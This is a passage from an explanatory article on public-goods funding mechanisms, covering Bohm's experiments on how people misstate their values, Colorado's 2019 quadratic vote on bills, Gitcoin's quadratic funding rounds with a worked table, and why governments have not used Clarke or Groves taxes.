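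The taxes would take a smaller share in larger groups. The gain from the reversals is probably harder to generalise, because it depends on how often a minority cares much more than the majority. Some members liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

In *Estimating the demand for public goods* (1972), the Swedish economist Peter Bohm tested whether people misstate their values when they have a reason to. He compared five ways of asking people what a real public good was worth to them, with actual payments at stake, and concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of misstatement.

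Bohm later took part in a project to finance a Swedish census. According to *A Mechanism for Allocating the Expenses of Public Goods*, the rule for sharing the cost gave participants reasons to misstate what they would pay, but the project still went ahead. This is only weak evidence that they were honest, because a good worth much more than it costs can be funded even when people greatly understate its value to them. The paper proposes two changes to the rule. One randomises whether a participant has a reason to overstate or understate. The other makes telling the truth a weakly dominant strategy, though people in the laboratory often failed to follow such strategies.

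### Quadratic schemes in use

The best-known use of quadratic voting in a legislature was in Colorado in 2019, when Democrats in the state's House of Representatives used it to rank bills competing for limited money. Each member had 100 tokens, and casting ten votes for one bill used all of them. An equal-pay bill came first. The ranking was advisory. Members could not spend the tokens on anything else, so the method was closer to Hylland and Zeckhauser's points than to votes bought with money. It showed which bills members cared about most, but not how much any bill was worth to them.

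Quadratic funding has had more use. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, adopted it soon after it was invented to pay for open-source software and other public goods. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) describes Gitcoin's rounds. Software foundations, charities and companies provide the subsidy, usually between $50,000 and $200,000 a round. Gitcoin staff or other organisers check each project by hand, and users then have a set period to donate any amount to any project.

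Since the pool is fixed, the projects compete for it. The table shows how three projects that each raise $100 would share a pool of $1,020 in proportion to the subsidy each would get under the full formula.

| Donors | Funding under the full formula | Subsidy under the full formula | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people give $25 each | 400 | 300 | 30 |
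| 100 people give $1 each | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 |

The single donor could make the first project look like the third by splitting the $100 among 100 invented names. Checking the projects by hand helps keep out fake ones, but it doesn't reveal fake donors to a genuine project.

A fixed pool also brings back some of the problem of paying for the subsidy, because a donor who attracts more money to one project takes it from others that the donor may also value. Gitcoin's rounds have shown that people will use the rule with real money, but they can't show whether each project gets the right amount, because nobody knows what the projects are worth to the donors.

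### Why governments have not adopted the taxes

No government is known to have set its budget with a Clarke or Groves tax. Groves and Ledyard wrote in a footnote that they were not suggesting it would be practical to apply their scheme directly, because their analysis did not explain how people would reach the equilibrium.

The Clarke tax doesn't need people to reach an equilibrium, but those who lose under it, like Cat, would have little reason to vote for it. The risk of coalitions and the weak reward for careful reporting would also count against it.

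The advantage over ordinary voting may also be small, as it was in the fraternity trials. A government would have to answer the objection that the tax gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

A government could learn more by trying the Clarke tax on a small decision first. In *Politik på prov* ("Putting policy to the test"), Bohm and Dufwenberg collected Swedish experiments of this kind for a government-commissioned report. A town that tried the tax on a single park would at least find out whether residents understand and accept it.
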